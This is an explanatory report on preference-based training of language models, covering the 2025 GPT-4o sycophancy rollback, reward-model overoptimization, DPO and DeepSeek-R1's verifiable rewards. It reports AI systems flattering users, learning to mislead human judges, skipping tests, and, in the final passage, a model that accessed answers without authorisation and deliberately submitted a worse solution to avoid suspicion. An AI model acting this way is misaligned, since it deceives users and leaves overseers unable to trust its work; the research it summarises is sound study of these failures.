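The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages long, as Willison (2026) notes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. In the card, Anthropic describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

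The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers, which suggests that Anthropic still pays people for some of this work. They may be comparing answers, but they could also be writing prompts or testing the model for weaknesses. The card's account of how Anthropic trained the model takes up less than a page.

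## The 2025 GPT-4o update and the cost of optimizing a learned reward too far

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, and withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy.

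OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders do not know how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

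Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch because the users had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when user trials look good.

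The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, as did the new reward signal. OpenAI's summarizers that copied text had passed their tests in 2019 for the same reason.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Collecting enough human labels to measure overoptimization in detail is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

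They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which, as in the 2020 summary experiments, keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the starting model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

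The score starts at zero, α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they turn into losses. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method.

Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the score is α²/(4β) = 0.8. The number of answers needed to reach a given distance follows from the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, which is log n − (n − 1)/n.

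| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers drawn per prompt | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

A developer who drew 22,000 answers per prompt would do no better than one who drew six, although the proxy score would keep rising. With reinforcement learning, true reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the peak is at a KL divergence of 7.4, and the whole gain is gone by 55.

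Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Part of the shortfall comes from selection. A proxy's score is true quality plus error, so the highest-scoring answers tend to be those with errors that most inflate their scores. With well-behaved errors, this makes the gains smaller than the proxy predicts but never reverses them. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Atari agents had exploited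 frozen reward models in a similar way.

The KL penalty is widely used, but in these experiments it worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance from the starting model, although the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

### Bad copies and bad judges

The gold model cannot be wrong in this experiment, because its scores define quality. The curves therefore show only what happens when a reward model predicts its judges' labels poorly. Gao and colleagues noted that the labels may also differ from what people really want, a problem their setup could not capture.

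When a reward model copies its judges badly, people dislike the result, and their new comparisons help correct the model. OpenAI's garbled gymnastics summary of 2020 was an example. If the judges themselves are wrong, they like the result, and further comparisons only train the reward model to reproduce their mistake more accurately. The GPT-4o update looks mostly like a case of wrong judges, since the users in the trial preferred it.

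### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

Sycophancy was common well before that update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98 percent of the time.

To see whether human preferences encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from them. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

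Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with them to answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2, itself trained on both human and AI feedback, scored the agreeing answer higher than a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the crowdworkers could not look anything up and each agreeing answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

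A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that optimization increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. Suppose agreeing answers all score 0.1 higher than corrections. By the Bradley–Terry formula, judges would choose agreement only 52.5 percent of the time. But with a KL penalty weight of 0.05, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.1/0.05), or 7.4. A model that initially agreed with 30 percent of false claims would then agree with 76 percent, while a more accurate model that started at 1 percent would reach 7 percent.

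Training runs may not reach that optimum, and other qualities also raise a reward model's score. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy decreased, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

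### Measurements from 2026

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters) whose developers had published a copy from each stage. The table shows their results averaged over the three models.

| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
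|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer under pressure | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flattering or failing to challenge users who ask for advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after preference training was 12 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions, in a stage with automatically checked rewards.

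These results are good evidence against blaming sycophancy on preference training alone. They are weaker evidence about RLHF, because all three models learned from comparisons without a separate reward model. Human preferences could also have influenced the models earlier, since developers often use existing assistants to write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and those assistants may already have learned to please people.

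Sycophancy is hard to measure because agreement is sometimes the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They also examined three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's 2022 data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, for which researchers recruited people in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement involved claims where agreement was appropriate.

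For false claims about morals or relationships, though, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment judges slightly favoured disagreement. The bias in human feedback therefore depends heavily on who the judges are and what instructions they receive.

Sycophancy also depends on the information a model is given about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI similarly observed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

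### Wrong answers that convince people

An answer can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. One version was trained with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote short programs. Its reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, not from a learned reward model. These tests imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

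The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges saw outputs for 250 questions per task, from before and after reinforcement learning. They earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
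|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the models' accuracy, but the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read, and even faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

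The experiment has a serious flaw, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code never gave the reward models the passage, so these models could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy received such a short extract that at least 86 percent of the questions could not be answered from it. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

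Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other two changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

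The human results still show that training for approval can produce wrong answers that people find more convincing. But the question-answering model had little chance to earn its reward by answering correctly, so the figures probably overstate the effect in a normal setup. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in practice.

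### Remedies for bad copies

Larger reward models are more robust. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the true score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, once there were more than about 2,000, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

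$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only a quarter. The formula also means that a developer should let the policy move further from its starting point only as fast as log M grows. Aouad and colleagues did not test this with human labels or with comparisons collected during training.

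Comparisons collected during training may be more useful. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, using four rounds instead of one would raise the score from 0.8 to about 1.9 at the distance where it previously peaked. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers had not tested. The prediction must also fail if the rounds become too short.

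Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that ensembles of reward models, like the one in the 2017 experiments, reduce overoptimization. Such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of one paper they cite, by Eisenstein and others (2023). Models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistakes.

Developers can also search for a reward model's mistakes before a policy learns to exploit them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes a method called REFORM. It generates a reply from a policy trained to give preferred answers, but at each step it picks, from the most likely next tokens, one that lowers the reward model's score. This should produce a good answer that the reward model underrates. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers that the reward model overrates. REFORM keeps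 the examples that the reward model ranks wrongly, adds them to the training data with the correct ranking, and retrains the reward model.

Pathmanathan and Huang did this for only 5 percent of the original comparisons. The new reward model was generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words, and it did as well as the original model on ordinary comparisons. But the method treats the human labels as correct, so it cannot remove a bias that the judges share.

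### Remedies for bad judges

Correcting the judges' mistakes requires information that their choices do not contain. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. A person or model must first recognise that the belief is false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting a more representative group of judges and balancing the data so that it does not reward agreement where correction is needed.

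Sharma and colleagues tried the simpler change of adding a request for truthful replies to the conversation that Claude 2's reward model read before scoring an answer. The answers it then selected were less sycophantic. To estimate how much a perfect judge would help, they had a model instructed to be sycophantic write 4,096 answers about each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75 percent of the answers the ordinary reward model picked as best were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for a judge that always preferred truthful answers. That judge still picked some sycophantic answers because the sycophantic model had written no truthful ones for some misconceptions.

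## Direct preference optimization and training without a separate reward model

Most remedies for overoptimization try to make the reward model more accurate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford, showed how to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry formula as RLHF, but applies them directly to the language model.

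### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the reward with a KL penalty that OpenAI's summarizers trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had already worked out the best policy for a known reward r. In full, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Developers therefore used reinforcement learning to approximate the best policy.

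Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the scores of two answers. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. If y_w is the answer the judge preferred and y_l is the other one, then

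$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The last step puts the model being trained, π_θ, in place of the unknown π* and adjusts it to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

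The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is the loss used to train a reward model, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the score. Researchers call that quantity the implicit reward. An explicit reward model is a separate network that outputs the score.

Suppose β is 0.1. At the start of training, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both log ratios are 0, the predicted preference is 50 percent and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the policy later becomes 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and one twentieth as likely to write the other. The log ratios are then 2 and −3, and multiplying them by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3. The gap of 0.5 gives a predicted preference of 62 percent and a loss of 0.47. If the judge had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 0.97.

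Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to the probability the model still assigns to the wrong ranking, which is 50 percent at the start of the example and 38 percent later. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and with high confidence therefore have little further effect.

### First results and adoption

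The original DPO experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Reddit summarization task, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's.

DPO's practical advantages over PPO mattered more for its adoption. PPO usually needs four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. The policy also has to generate new answers throughout training, which is slow. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on existing answers.

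Developers of open models adopted DPO within months. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral-Instruct among the strong models trained this way. Lambert dates Zephyr to October 2023 and Tülu 2 to November 2023. In 2024, Meta used DPO instead of PPO for Llama 3, but kept a reward model to select answers for supervised fine-tuning.

Tülu 3 (2024) put DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Olmo 3, released by the Allen Institute for AI in November 2025, follows the same order. But Apertus 1.5, one of the models examined in *Represented but misread* (2026), went through reinforcement learning before DPO.

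Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained with DPO on pairs of answers that no person had compared. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred answer to each prompt, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter development model to imitate the preferred answers, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The team suspects that the model had already learned from answers better than the preferred ones, so it could learn only from the contrast between the two answers in each pair.

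In a separate test, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning. Adding DPO alone raised the average to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, and both together raised it to 74.1. These figures come from single runs, but they suggest the two methods complement each other.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same labelled pairs. PPO had a higher average score on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. Averaged across the datasets, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

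The choice of data made a much larger difference than the choice of algorithm. Average scores for models trained with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, while the average gap between the algorithms was 0.7 points. PPO gained little from a better reward model. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on school mathematics.

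Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found larger gaps. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, PPO raised a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 15.2 to 22.4 percent. The model trained with DPO solved none of the problems and wrote many meaningless snippets. But PPO's reward in this test came from running the programs, so the result is little evidence about learned rewards.

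PPO also needed careful tuning. Basic PPO cut the same model's success rate on introductory problems in another benchmark from 38.6 to 18.0 percent. Larger batches and two other changes raised the rate to 44.4 percent. A developer without time for such tuning might well do better with DPO.

### Fixed answers and fresh ones

In its original form, DPO learns only from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, whereas PPO learns from answers the policy has just written. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well the method would generalise beyond its data, and much of the later work concerns this difference between fixed and newly written answers.

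Xu and colleagues tested it on a dataset of safe and unsafe answers. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on unrelated instructions. In some runs, they then fine-tuned it on the dataset's safe answers before starting DPO or PPO. Helpfulness in the table is a reward model's score relative to a published model.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated instructions only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
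| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers, then four rounds of DPO on fresh answers | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

In each round of iterative DPO, the latest model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs. This closed the gap with PPO in safety but not in helpfulness. On ordinary dialogue the difference was small. GPT-4 preferred PPO 36 percent of the time and iterative DPO 28 percent of the time.

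Tajwar and others, cited by Ivison and colleagues, found that fresh answers are important when the best answers are far from what the starting model usually writes. If the starting model already writes good answers fairly often, a fixed dataset may be enough.

Two papers from 2026 aim to get the same benefit with fewer resources. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* attributes the weakness to a training signal that covers only the two stored answers, and adds a penalty based on the reference model's own most likely answer. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* reports that iterative DPO consistently beat the fixed-data version, and that an explicit preference model was better than the implicit one at judging newly generated answers. Its method therefore brings a separate preference model back into training.

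### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, which was 5 in the earlier example. The gap is still 5, and the loss still 0.47, if the preferred answer falls to one twentieth of its original probability and the rejected answer falls to about one three-thousandth. This happens easily when the two answers share much of their wording, because lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

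The lost probability has to go to other answers, which may be worse. Xu and colleagues give an extreme example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two 50 percent each and never writes the third. A judge prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, so a policy that writes the first answer 10 percent of the time and the third 90 percent minimizes the loss. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would rule this policy out, because the reference model never writes the third answer.

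Real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but the problem also appears in practice. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely. When they used DPO to teach a Llama 3 model to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. One remedy, which Meta used for Llama 3, is to add a loss term that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer.

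### How much of the 2017 method DPO replaced

DPO removed the separate reward model and a training stage, but it still uses pairwise comparisons and assumes that they depend on the difference between two scores. Like a separate reward model, it therefore cannot represent circular preferences. It also does not prevent overoptimization.

DPO could not have replaced the reward model in the 2017 experiments either. Assmus and colleagues explain that DPO needs complete attempts that start from the same situation, in an environment without chance events. The clips that people judged in 2017 usually began in different situations, so the Z terms would not have cancelled. Text avoids both problems because the two answers share a prompt and the only randomness comes from sampling the model's tokens.

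Developers can use DPO for agents by comparing whole attempts at the same task. *OffSeeker* (2026) used about 21,000 pairs of attempts to train a research agent without the cost of online reinforcement learning. A language model scored the attempts, and the pairs came from the two best and two worst attempts at each task.

More importantly, DPO gives up an objective that researchers can test separately from the policy, which Leike and colleagues had counted as a main advantage of reward modeling. Researchers can calculate DPO's implicit reward for any answer, but because that reward comes from the policy itself, a bad score may mean that the model learned the wrong goal or that training failed in some other way. A developer who wants a different policy also has to train on the comparisons again, whereas an explicit reward model can be reused.

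Inspecting the comparisons is not always a good substitute. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12 to 32 percent during DPO, yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs contained a factual correction by a user, and none showed the model wrongly giving in.

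The researchers traced the increase largely to the models that wrote the answers. The large Qwen model, which wrote the preferred answers in about half the pairs, was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one that wrote the rejected answers. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut it to 0.6 percent. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. Tülu 3's pairs, which came from a larger pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy.

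An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs might have learned the same bias. But developers could have tested that model before training a policy, as Sharma and colleagues did when they gave Claude 2's reward model a set of common misconceptions. With DPO, developers can only look for the bias after training the policy.

In many training pipelines, DPO has replaced PPO more than it has replaced the scoring of answers. Lambert's 2026 outline of post-training lists DPO, PPO and selecting the best answers as alternative ways to use the scores of new answers.

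## DeepSeek-R1 and rewards that can be checked automatically

DPO removed the separate reward model but kept the comparisons. For mathematics and programming, developers found they needed neither, because a program can check whether an answer is right. *Tülu 3* (November 2024) gave this method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and added it as a final stage after preference training. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that got most of its reasoning ability from such rewards and described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

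A verifiable reward is a hand-written rule, like the game score that led OpenAI's boat-racing agent to drive in circles in 2016. Such a rule works better for mathematics than for boat racing because in mathematics, as in chess, there is a definite fact about whether the model has succeeded.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, without any supervised fine-tuning first. It used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. For mathematics problems, the model earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if not. For programming problems, the reward came from running the code on test cases. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but no reward depended on what the reasoning said.

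The researchers called the result R1-Zero. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy rose during training from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent, or 77.9 percent in a revised version of the paper. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. The rules did not require any of this, but answers that included checking were presumably right more often.

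R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek's rules did not cover readability, the kind of gap in an evaluation that Leike and colleagues had warned about in 2018.

### Group-relative policy optimization

DeepSeek trained the model with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each one, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

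$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four answers and two are correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

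| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | no signal | no signal |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a question it always or never solves. As in PPO, the objective gives no further benefit for changing a token's probability beyond a set limit in one update, which keeps the steps small.

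PPO estimates advantages with a value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. The value model has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is especially difficult with long reasoning because the policy may later reverse what it has written. GRPO has no value model, which saves memory and computation. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but nearly caught up after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is convenience. Lambert adds in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, that the training data usually matters more than the algorithm.

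DeepSeek also loosened the KL penalty by periodically replacing the reference model with the latest policy. The policy could then move far from its starting point over thousands of steps. OpenAI could not have safely done this with its summarizers, because the penalty had to keep their output close to the kind of text that people had judged.

### Why a correct check does not wear out

*DeepSeek-R1* reports not using a learned reward model on reasoning tasks because the policy may exploit the reward model's mistakes during large-scale training, and because retraining the reward model takes extra compute and complicates the whole process.

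Exploitation is the most important of these. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality eventually fell because the policy found answers that the proxy overrated. A check that is always right cannot overrate an answer, so a rising score means the model is solving more problems, however long it has trained and however far it has moved from its starting point. Developers can therefore put far more computing into reinforcement learning before it stops helping. They also do not need human judgements of the new policy's answers, which reward models had needed to stay accurate.

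Verifiable rewards are also the clearest example of the 2018 assumption that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing one, because a short program can evaluate it.

Developers need a large supply of problems with known answers, rather than judges. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

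Even these checks were imperfect. A random guess on a science question with four options earns the full reward a quarter of the time, whatever the reasoning. Many contest problems had no public test cases, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate them. The researchers threw out tests that correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known wrong solutions, but a solution with a new kind of mistake could still have passed.

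### The full recipe and its learned rewards

DeepSeek wanted a model that people would enjoy using, so R1 itself went through four stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of long, readable reasoning. They made these largely from R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and another model had rewritten.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for staying in one language.
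3. They collected about 600,000 correct answers from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the mixture.
4. They ran reinforcement learning on all kinds of prompts. Rules still scored the reasoning problems, while two reward models trained on ranked answers scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the fourth stage's 1,700 steps. It kept this phase short because a policy has more chance to exploit a model-based reward as training goes on. At least some of the rankings probably came from AI, since the paper includes instructions for a model that compares two assistants' answers.

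The revised paper gives scores for each stage. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are tests of general chat in which a language model judges the answers.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (percent correct) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (percent of wins) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
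| ArenaHard (percent of wins) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

In stage 2, reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers raised the AIME score by 15 points and made little difference to chat. The last stage added 25 points on AlpacaEval and less than 2 on AIME. This suggests that learned rewards still contributed a lot to how pleasant the model was to talk to, although the last stage combined learned and automatically checked rewards and also improved programming. Part of the gain in chat may also reflect agreement between AI judges, since the reward models and the tests both relied on them.

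In January 2025, these scores put R1 roughly level with OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the previous month. Its Codeforces rating was higher than that of 96.3 percent of human contestants. DeepSeek credited much of R1's potential to the base model. How much reinforcement learning can add to pretraining is a separate question.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An incomplete check becomes less reliable as a model is trained against it, as with the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward for programming. Agents that can edit their own test files can also cheat directly, for example by marking a difficult test to be skipped.

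Developers call this reward hacking, and it can be a narrow habit that involves no thought about the reward. Reward-seeking is broader. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its work) will reward and acts on them, even against the wishes of its users or developers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for its task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

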